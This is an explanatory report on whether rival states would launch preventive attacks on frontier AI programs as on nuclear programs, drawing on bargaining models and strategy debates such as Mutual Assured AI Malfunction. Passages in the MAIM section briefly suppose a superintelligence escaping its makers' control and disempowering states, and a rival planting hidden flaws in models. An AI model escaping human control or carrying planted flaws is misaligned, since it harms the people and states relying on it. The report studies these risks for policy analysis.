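# How nuclear weapons programs differ from frontier AI investment, and whether the differences make rivals more or less likely to act preventively

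## When states attack a rival's weapons program

Preventive action is any step a state takes to stop or delay a rival's future gain in power. It ranges from export controls, which deny the rival needed inputs, to war. A preventive attack is preventive action by force or sabotage. Nuclear weapons programs are the classic target because a state with the bomb is much harder to invade or coerce, and building the first bomb takes years, which gives the state's enemies time to act. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is probably the best-known case. Political scientists have developed extensive theory about when such attacks happen and why states leave many programs alone.

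Several writers now apply that theory to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to the developers that train them. They worry most about two thresholds: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A state that reached either one first might gain a large military lead, and a rival that saw this coming might prefer to stop it. Unlike a bomb program, frontier AI advances by degrees, gets most of its investment from private firms, has many competing developers, and has large civilian value. Each difference could make a preventive attack more or less likely, and it is hard to say which without first understanding how the nuclear theory explains such attacks.

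### Why the bargain fails

The theory starts with the question of why states go to war at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives two reasons why even rational leaders might fail to agree on one. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about both. The second is a commitment problem, in which states can see a bargain that would suit them all, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

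The second answer matters for weapons programs. A power shift is a change over time in how well each state would do in a war against the other. The rising state gains from the shift, and the declining state loses. The rising state would like to promise that it will keep treating the declining state as it does now if it is left alone. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force exists to hold it to its word. The declining state knows this and may choose to fight while its chances are still good.

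In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rival it never expects to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia; the war aimed to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil supply and the bargaining leverage that went with it. The problem arises even when both sides agree on who is stronger and by how much, and understand what the other wants, so better intelligence and franker diplomacy do not solve it. A rising state could ease the problem by giving up part of its new strength, and Fearon notes that it may have good reason to.

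A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, answers an attack that the attacker believes to be imminent, and its motive is the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division of what they dispute can hold, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even the governments of 1914, which put great weight on striking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important.

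Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preemptive and preventive war share a mechanism. A state that keeps talking when it could have struck first gives its opponent the chance to do so, and waiting therefore shifts power against it. The distinction still matters in practice because preemption happens in a crisis, over hours or days, whereas a preventive attacker may have years to choose its moment and may attack a country that has no plan to attack anyone. Writing on AI often blurs the terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's commitment problem to a state close to superintelligence, uses "pre-emptive" to describe a war with a preventive motive.

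### How fast a shift has to be

Countries often gain or lose power relative to one another, and most of these shifts don't lead to war. A simple model shows when a shift does lead to war.

Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. The rising state makes the offers, the declining state accepts or fights, and a war settles the division for good. If it fights now, the declining state wins everything with probability p. Win or lose, it pays a cost c, measured as a share of the flow, in every later period as well as this one. It values each period at a fraction δ (delta) of the one before, so that an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1−δ) today. War now is therefore worth

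(p − c) / (1 − δ).

Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall next period by an amount Δ and stay there. From then on the rising state will offer only just enough to make war not worth the trouble, which is p − Δ − c per period. Today it can be as generous as it likes, but it has only today's flow to hand over, and that is worth 1. The best peace available to the declining state is then worth

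1 + δ(p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

It attacks if war is worth more than that. Rearranging gives the speed condition, the rule that a declining state attacks only if power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate it:

Δ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c) / δ.

The term 1 − p + c is the gap between the whole flow and what the declining state could get by force in a period, so it measures how much room the rising state has to buy its rival off. The inequality is equivalent to Fearon's, which counts the cost of war once instead of spreading it over all later periods.

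The numbers in this example are invented for this report and do not estimate any real risk. If p is 0.6, c is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the largest drop in its chance of winning that a declining state will accept is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.067. It will therefore accept a drop of five percentage points, because the rising state can compensate it from today's benefits. If the drop is a sudden 0.4, the declining state prefers war, which is worth 4 to it, over peace, which is worth 1 because it gets everything today and nothing afterwards. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.2 per period, fighting is worth 4 to the declining state and 2 to the rising state, while an even split forever would be worth 5 to each. Both would accept that split if the rising state could commit to it, but it cannot.

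How far should one trust the 0.067? It depends heavily on who gains from keeping the peace. In the model the rising state makes the offers and so keeps the whole saving from avoiding war. Powell put the condition in a more general form that does not give it this advantage. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting, and B the value of everything there is to divide. War is then unavoidable when

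δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side of the inequality is the growth in what the rising state can take by force, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. Powell's limit is higher than the baseline because he assumes the declining state will get the most its rival could credibly leave it after the shift. If each side loses 0.2 per period by fighting, the limit in the example rises from 0.067 to about 0.47, and the drop of 0.4 no longer leads to war. The baseline numbers therefore describe a harsh case, in which the declining state expects no concessions after the shift. For drops between the two limits, whether war occurs depends on how the rising state will bargain once it is stronger.

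The starting balance of power matters too. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, pointed out that the left side of Powell's inequality combines the size of the shift with the rising state's strength before it. If the shift and the savings from peace are held fixed, war becomes more likely the weaker the rising state is at the outset. The same is true of the speed condition, where raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the limit from 0.067 to 0.044. A dominant state already gets most of the flow, so a weak challenger has little left to offer it. On this logic, a great power should tolerate a smaller gain by a minor state than by a near equal.

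### Programs in plain view and hidden ones

The model so far assumes an exogenous power shift, one that happens whatever the rising government decides, such as a shift caused by decades of faster economic growth. A weapons program is endogenous because the government chooses whether to pursue it. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous, and that this changes the prediction because a government that expects an attack if it builds the weapon can decide not to build it. They model this choice as a two-period game.

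1. The first state, the target, decides whether to invest in a weapon. Investing costs k, and the weapon is ready in the second period.
2. Its rival receives a noisy signal. If the target has invested, the rival detects it with probability s. If it has not, nothing shows up. A clean reading can therefore mean that there is no program, or that the rival has missed one.
3. The rival attacks or makes an offer. An attack stops the program.
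4. If there was no attack, the two bargain again in the second period, with the target stronger if it invested.

Write w(0) for what the target could secure by war without the weapon and w(1) for what it could secure with it. If

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

the discounted gain does not cover the cost, and the target leaves the weapon alone even if nobody objects. Suppose it does cover the cost. The next thing to compare is the gain with the total cost of a war. If war would destroy more than the shift is worth, the rival puts up with the weapon, and the target arms in peace.

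That leaves the dangerous case, in which the weapon is worth building and also worth a war to stop. If the rival sees everything, the result is peace. The target knows that an investment will draw an attack, so that it would pay k and get nothing for it, and it does not invest. The threat of war does its work without a war. This still holds with imperfect detection, so long as

(1 − s) δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

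that is, so long as the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it stays below the cost.

When detection is worse than that, neither side can stick to one course of action. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack and arming would be pointless, but if the target never armed, the rival would never attack and arming would be safe. In equilibrium, the target arms some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks even when it detects no program. Debs and Monteiro's formulas show this pattern with numbers that are again invented: δ is 0.9, the weapon adds 0.4 to what the target can secure, the program costs 0.1, and a war destroys 0.2 of one period's flow.

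| Chance of detecting a program | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 71% | 64% | 20% |
| 70% | 81% | 60% | 2% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | none |

The threshold is about 72 percent. Below it, better intelligence substantially reduces mistaken wars but lowers the overall chance of war only slowly. The target also arms more often, because the rival becomes less willing to attack when intelligence shows no weapons program. Above the threshold, programs and wars both disappear. I would not rely on the exact figures, which change with every input, but the sudden drop follows from the structure of the game, because deterrence depends on whether the target expects to be caught, and partly effective surveillance may not create that expectation.

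In the model, the rival already offers the target only what it could get by fighting, so an attack leaves the target no worse off than that offer would have. If the target is caught, it loses only its investment, k, so only the prospect of wasting that investment deters it.

Debs and Monteiro also extended the game to an endless series of periods, in which a strike prevents the target from arming for N periods. When strikes are more effective, meaning N is larger, a larger share of attacks are mistaken. When the rival sees no sign of a program, it must attack just often enough to leave the target indifferent between arming and not arming, and that frequency does not depend on N. But a longer-lasting strike is more tempting, so the rival will hold back in these cases only if the target arms less often. The rival therefore attacks as often as before when it sees no sign of a program, but a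 hidden program is less likely to exist, so a larger share of its attacks hit a state that was not arming. Wars become less frequent within this dangerous range, but the range itself widens because strikes that were not worthwhile before now are.

A rival can sometimes keep the target unarmed by offering it concessions. But each concession makes war more attractive to the rival, because a successful war would keep the target unarmed without them. Debs and Monteiro show that such a deal can fail even between very patient states.

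The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 illustrates the argument. The United States attacked a far weaker country on ambiguous evidence that it was building forbidden weapons, and inspectors afterwards found no active nuclear program. In the model's terms, this was a mistaken preventive war. The United States could not rule out a hidden program, and invasion looked like a permanent remedy with acceptable losses, since removing the government is about as lasting a remedy as force can achieve. The model can therefore explain the invasion without assuming a lie or a blunder, though it cannot rule out either.

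Debs later sketched the Iraq case differently, as a failure of assurance. If Washington stood to gain from a war whatever Iraq did, Saddam Hussein had no reason to let inspectors work freely, because openness would not have saved him. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since a government that expects an attack regardless will hide things, which keeps outside information about its weapons program poor. The remedy in the first account is better inspections, while in the second it is a believable promise not to attack a country that passes them. Iraq is a single case, picked to illustrate a model, so it cannot settle whether poor information or the lack of assurance mattered more.

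### How close the program is

In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, a program that goes unnoticed for one period succeeds. Real programs take years, and nobody knows how many. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) includes that uncertainty in its model. One state already has a new military technology, and the other may acquire it in any period with some probability. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a development program succeeds in that period. Bas and Coe assume that neither state can control the spread, so their model follows the program's progress instead of the decision to arm.

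A large shift is no longer enough for war. The state that has the weapon also asks how likely the shift is to come soon, and how long it will last. In the small model used above, the speed condition then applies to the expected loss. With the same invented numbers, a possible drop of 0.4 that arrives with probability λ brings an attack only if 0.4λ exceeds 0.067, which means λ above one in six. (Bas and Coe's own version is stricter. The shift must also exceed the two sides' combined costs of war, much as in Powell's condition.)

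If λ grows as the program advances, the declining state has reason to wait. There is no point in fighting a damaging war while the program's success looks remote. The case for attack strengthens each period until λ is high enough to justify war. Waiting is risky, though, because the program may succeed while λ is still low. In the example, a program with a one-in-ten chance of success per period never justifies an attack, yet it has a 41 percent chance of succeeding within five periods.

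The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but it did not attack before the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly. Some historians stress that it was unprepared for another war or had moral qualms about starting one. Bas and Coe think that American leaders also expected to have much more time than they got, and they find some evidence for this. When a state lets a rival get the weapon, a count of attacks can't show whether it judged that war was never worthwhile or meant to act and missed its chance.

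In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state hides the existence of its program, whereas in Bas and Coe's model the rival knows the program exists, as the United States knew of the Soviet effort and Egypt of Israel's, and the arming state hides its progress. If the rival could watch every step, it would wait until the last one and then attack, nearly certain of what it was preventing. If it sees nothing, it has to spread its guesses over many years, and the program never looks likely enough to succeed in any single year to justify a war. A state whose program really is going slowly may do better to let inspectors confirm it, while one making rapid progress wants to keep them out. Merely claiming slow progress persuades nobody, because both kinds of state would claim it.

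The same model covers the stage before either side has the weapon, which most closely matches the situation with AGI or superintelligence today. War can break out even at this stage, and is more likely when one side is clearly better placed to get the technology first, and when both expect the first success to lead to war, so that holding off gains them little. Bas and Coe suggest the Six-Day War of 1967 as an example. They think Israel's nuclear program played a part in its origins, before any belligerent had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though they acknowledge that the historical work behind this reading is controversial. They add that war at this stage is less likely when states cannot foresee what the next technology will do or who will get it.

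Their later article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), restores one state's choice of whether to invest, while the other state observes its efforts and progress imperfectly over time. The decision to attack then depends on an intelligence estimate of how close the program is to success, which requires some agreed idea of what success would look like.

### Four assumptions behind the nuclear models

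The models differ on many points, including who holds the bargaining power and what the rival can see, but they share four assumptions. These fit nuclear weapons fairly well but may not hold for AI.

In two models of preventive war, a state either has the weapon or does not. The target's strength in Debs and Monteiro's game is either w(0) or w(1), and in Bas and Coe's the balance of power jumps when the technology arrives. The jump makes the shift fast and gives the declining state a last moment to act. This is a simplification even for nuclear weapons, since some states stop at nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one. AI models improve from one release to the next, and it is not obvious which release would be equivalent to acquiring the bomb.

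In a nuclear weapons program, the government that pays for the weapon is also the one that would use it and the one the rival threatens. To deter the program, the rival has to influence a single decision maker, who weighs the gain from the weapon against the risk of attack. Most of the money in frontier AI, by contrast, comes from firms, which answer to investors and customers and may give little thought to whether a foreign government will strike.

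A state pursuing nuclear weapons has one program, with its knowledge, materials and equipment in a few places under one authority, so an attack on it can keep the attacker safe for a long time. When several AI developers work at a similar level, whether in one country or several, stopping one of them may delay the threat very little.

A nuclear weapons program has little value apart from the weapon. In the models, the gain from investing is purely military, and the state cannot recover k, the cost of investing. The risk of being caught therefore deters investment, because a state that is caught and attacked has spent k and gained nothing. An AI developer can sell its models to businesses and consumers long before they change any military balance, so it may have earned back its costs by the time a rival decides that the program is dangerous. A strike at that point would also destroy something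 that many civilians use, some of them perhaps in the attacker's own country.

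## The view that advanced AI invites prevention as the bomb did

Some writers think advanced AI will provoke preventive attacks much as nuclear weapons programs have, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. The best-known version of this view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage, so they think MAIM already describes relations among the leading AI powers.

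The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens a preventive attack in response to a research project. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, as in Debs and Monteiro's game when detection is reliable.

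If the leading state builds a superintelligence and controls it, that state may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. If it loses control, the system could disempower both the state and its rivals. The nuclear models do not include the danger of losing control, which makes the commitment problem worse because even a leading state whose good intentions nobody doubted could not promise to keep control of a system far more capable than its makers.

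Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also do not expect caution to hold the leader back. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. "If the choice is stark—risk omnicide or lose—some might take that gamble," they write, in a passage that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A rival that expects the leader to take that gamble has little reason to wait for the result.

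### The premises of MAIM

Oscar Delaney restates the case for MAIM as three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He makes the United States the leader and China the rival, though the logic fits any pair of rivals. He suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

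1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney draws on the original paper, its critics, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to those critics, and adds his own points.

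The case for expecting disempowerment depends on AI speeding up its own development. Once AI systems can do most of the research that improves AI, a small lead could quickly become a large one, which the leader could turn into economic and then military superiority. If this takeoff is very fast, China may not see it coming, and if it is very slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to notice and respond. But spies can follow a project more easily than anyone can predict what an unprecedented technology will do, and influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. Delaney estimates the probability that the premise is true at about 70 percent.

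China's options for attack range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons, though Delaney thinks the more severe ones are much less likely. The main reason to attack would again be the commitment problem. China would not trust an all-powerful United States to respect its sovereignty, and Washington could hardly bind itself in advance. Delaney considers one way it might, which is to write into its AI systems' governing rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor that lacks the same rule. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. A commitment that worked would remove the cause of preventive war assumed in the nuclear models, but China would have to be able to verify the rule, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict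 limit on itself.

Fear of retaliation would discourage China from attacking, and so might the expectation that it could catch up by its own efforts or by stealing American models. China would also lack a clear red line, an observable point in the American program at which it could say it would act. Delaney assigns this premise a probability of about 60 percent.

He gives the same probability to the United States backing down. The American public would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and if China were worried enough to attack, it might well agree to limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. But hawks might prevail in Washington, or the government might think China was bluffing. It might also move its AI work into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places. That would take time and money, and AI computing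 is now concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage. Even without destroying anything, China might make the United States hesitate to trust a model with military tasks by plausibly claiming to have planted hidden flaws in it.

Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they also imply two probabilities that matter more for judging the risk of war. The chance of a Chinese attack that causes a serious delay is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), and the chance that such an attack occurs and the United States does not back down is about 17 percent.

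The multiplication gives only a rough estimate. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and that the United States may never openly race if it expects to have to back down. His second premise also counts only attacks that happen, so it would be false if the threat alone kept the United States from racing, even though MAIM would have worked perfectly.

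### Whether states will do it and whether they should

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will stop each other from racing to superintelligence. It also recommends that governments make this arrangement more stable, arguing that developing AI slowly under mutual threat is the safest path available. Readers have often conflated these two claims, which Delaney calls descriptive and normative MAIM.

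Whether China would attack is a separate question from whether an attack would leave the world better off. China might well attack, and the result might be a nuclear war that leaves everyone worse off than an American monopoly would have. Or China might be too cautious to attack, even though a forced slowdown would have given researchers the time they needed to make superintelligence safe. Delaney's comparison depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the control problem with and without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominates. People who agree about what states will do can still disagree about all three.

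The two strategies then lead to opposite practical advice. A government that wanted MAIM to work would build its data centers in remote places, where a rival could sabotage them with fewer deaths, and would forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that foreign spies could see what it was doing. A government that preferred to race would harden and disperse its facilities and commit itself to severe retaliation. The advice to remain visible fits Debs and Monteiro's result, but it carries a risk mostly absent from the nuclear case, because a spy or criminal who can inspect a model may be able to copy it. Delaney finds common ground in research on verification, which would help both sides enforce a slowdown if they agreed on one.

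### Why racing gives the rival a reason to attack

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use similar reasoning to argue against racing to superintelligence. The case for racing rests mainly on the belief that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive advantage. If that is true and the rival knows it, the rival has as strong a reason to stop the leader as the leader has to continue. A government that justifies racing by this advantage should therefore plan on the assumption that its rival also recognizes it.

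Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 argument that the United States should compete fiercely for a lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. His plan seems to depend on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. Afterwards, Washington would have to frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses.

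The objection establishes only that a rival has a motive to attack. The rival may still lack the means, or fear retaliation more than defeat. Someone who favors racing can therefore accept Katzke and Futerman's point and bet that China will hold back, but must then defend that bet openly, including the risk that China attacks.

Rendall and colleagues note that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have gone to preventive war before, but they give several reasons to doubt that states would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's program. Missile strikes might do more damage, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either one going to war over activity that looks harmless.

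Rendall and colleagues' main argument that AI could still provoke preventive action draws on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might run a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The crisis supports this only in part, because the missiles were visible in photographs and American leaders already knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas evidence of rapid self-improvement would probably be technical and open to dispute.

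They also describe paths to war that do not depend on a commitment problem. AI capabilities are much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side might overrate its own strength and expect to win. That is closer to Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, and better measurement would help with it. If one side feared that AI could locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might launch a preemptive strike in a crisis. Because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Such a war might include attacks on data centers that neither government would have ordered in peacetime, a possibility Delaney also raises.

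Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. That talk could also provoke an attack if it convinced Beijing that the United States was close to a decisive advantage and meant to use it.

### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

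Most of this literature treats China as the likely attacker. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the reverse. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that officials run an exercise to learn at what point and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI.

The passages TechRadar quotes from Stokes are more cautious than its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which makes this sound like a call for war. Stokes lists physical infiltration and cyberattack as ways to sabotage a leading state's AGI, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His final option is missile and bomb strikes, which he calls the most dangerous. He asks officials to consider such strikes in advance but does not propose carrying them out.

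The rest of the report gives reasons to hesitate before acting preventively. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength and influence, and might sometimes fail. The longer that takes, the more time a lagging state has for less drastic responses. The report recommends one such response, preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's technology if China builds AGI first. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. An American strike might therefore hit a program that was not trying to build AGI.

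*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It also warned that people from such think tanks often move into government and could take the idea with them. Neither a think tank's recommendation nor an angry editorial is good evidence of what a government would do. But planning for such attacks could weaken deterrence if it convinced China that it might be attacked however it behaved, which is the failure of assurance that Debs saw in Iraq.

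### What becomes of the four differences

People who hold this view mostly expect that AI progress will not stay gradual. They think rapid self-improvement would cause the kind of large, fast shift in power that a bomb causes in the nuclear models. Delaney, however, sees no threshold at which arriving a week early would bring supremacy, and thinks the gap between the two sides matters instead. CNAS accepts that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one, and wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models.

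Firms get less attention. Delaney treats each country as a single decision maker, admits that this fits China better than the United States, and adds that Washington would become more involved once China began to attack. That may well be right, but the assumption would then hold only after deterrence had failed. If firms decide how fast to move before then, a threat aimed at the White House may not influence the people making those decisions. Rendall and colleagues discuss firms mainly as lobbyists, which they think have helped spread the story of a race with China. They also note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Such a government program would remove much of this difference between AI development and nuclear weapons programs.

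MAIM was designed for rivalry between great powers and is paired with nonproliferation, which is meant to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups. That leaves out capable developers who are neither rogues nor part of the leading project. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They raise both points in discussing safety and arms control, but the points also make it less likely that a strike could remove the danger for long.

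AI's civilian value is used to argue both sides. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war over a rival's AI program, partly because of that value. Delaney adds that AI facilities are so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack could look more aggressive than the attacker intended. CNAS, however, sees faster economic growth as one way AGI could shift power between the two countries, so commercial success could itself alarm a rival.

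### Why everything depends on a decisive advantage

This view depends most on the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. In Delaney's version, the other two premises are conditional on China expecting to be disempowered. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on the same belief to explain both why anyone would race and why anyone would attack a racer.

The small model from the previous section shows how much work the belief does when the rivals have nuclear weapons. The numbers are again invented for this report. Keep the declining state's chance of winning at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, so that war now is worth 10 × (0.6 − c), where c is the cost of war per period. Suppose first that the worst a stronger rival can do is to take the whole of the flow that the two states are dividing. Peace is then worth at least 1 to the declining state, because it can have all of today's flow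 and can never get less than nothing afterwards. Once c reaches 0.5, no power shift leads to war, however large or fast it is. (The speed condition does not show this limit, because its formula holds only for shifts that leave the declining state with something.)

A nuclear war would presumably cost more than that. If c is 0.8, war is worth −2, and the declining state attacks only if the future it expects after the shift is worse than getting nothing. In this example, it would have to expect to lose everything in dispute plus more than a third of the flow in every later period, since 1 − 9 × ⅓ = −2. An ordinary advantage in trade or conventional arms does not create a risk of such a loss, but a decisive strategic advantage does, because its holder could overthrow the rival state's government or end that state's independence.

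Without that belief, the case for prevention supports only less drastic measures. A state that expected AI to make its rival richer and somewhat stronger could still have good reason to restrict chip exports, steal models or perhaps disrupt a training run, but it would have very little reason to fire missiles at a nuclear power.

A government that expected to be disempowered would have the same motive to attack whether or not it was right, and one that dismissed superintelligence as fantasy would leave even a real danger alone. Delaney is more confident of this premise than of his other two, but it is the one Fearon disputes, because he doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

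## Two views on which the nuclear model misleads

Fearon's doubt is part of a broader argument that AI gives states less reason to attack each other than bomb programs did. Its proponents think strategists have followed the nuclear comparison too closely and so overestimate the danger. Others, several of them at the American research organization RAND, think the comparison understates the danger. Nuclear rivals could be fairly sure that a major attack would be obvious and that the victim could retaliate. An attack on an AI program may not be obvious, and the victim may not be able to retaliate.

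### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AGI

Fearon makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he thinks nuclear weapons changed world politics mainly because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. It would be almost helpless against a determined great power without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. America's far larger arsenal has given Washington no noticeable power to make the Kim family stop its weapons program.

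Fearon sees no reason why the wealth that AGI might create should overcome a small nuclear arsenal if size and wealth cannot do so today. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, and earlier wars to wrestling matches. A nuclear power that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the result depends on how much each side cares about the stakes as well as on its strength.

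AGI could undo this by letting its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop all those that are launched. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test under real conditions. AGI might improve the plan, but Fearon cannot see how it could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target would also respond, and could add decoys or hide weapons at sea or even inside the attacker's own country. A cyberattack might disable the systems that carry launch orders, but only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The cyberattack itself would be much harder if the target kept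 those systems strictly separate from outside networks.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense would be even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys give a defender more objects to track. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other routes open. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring huge volumes of drugs into a country despite great efforts to stop them, they could bring in small nuclear devices too. He seems to doubt that AGI would detect those devices.

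Fearon objects to particular scenarios and, just as much, to arguments that assume AGI may have any power the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he argues, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research immediately. In his view, even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, or foresee exactly how a complex crisis will unfold. Nor could it turn a brilliant design into a working weapon without factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He has no answer to one scenario, in which AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry.

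This argument is strong for conquest but weaker for lesser aims. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also accepts that governments worried about their arsenals might make costly and dangerous changes to how they deploy and control them. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might in some respects make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack. But the uncertainty Fearon relies on affects both sides, because the target could not be sure that a first strike would fail any more than the attacker could be sure that it would succeed.

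### No equivalent of the first bomb

Fearon assumes that AGI might arrive suddenly and asks what it could do. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, question whether AI has any moment comparable to getting the bomb. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, which they think helps explain why Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in 2025. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose benefits depend on how well they perform and how widely people use them.

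Horowitz and Kahn also see no AI equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can make and which every bomb requires. Advanced chips come closest, because a handful of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate their supply. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, export controls give Chinese firms a reason to develop substitutes, and better algorithms can reduce the computing power that a model needs. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. On their account, chip controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot prevent it.

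Horowitz and Kahn are arguing against an international agency for AI modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, so the implications for preventive attacks are less clear. A government that sees no single moment of danger has less reason to attack on any given day. But export controls and inspections have been the main alternatives to force, and if they cannot hold back a rival's AI, a government that fears that AI has fewer peaceful ways to respond. They concede that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their case is therefore weaker for that possibility, which most worries supporters of MAIM, than for AI as it exists now.

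### Four conditions for an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), however, assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether states would go to war over it. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

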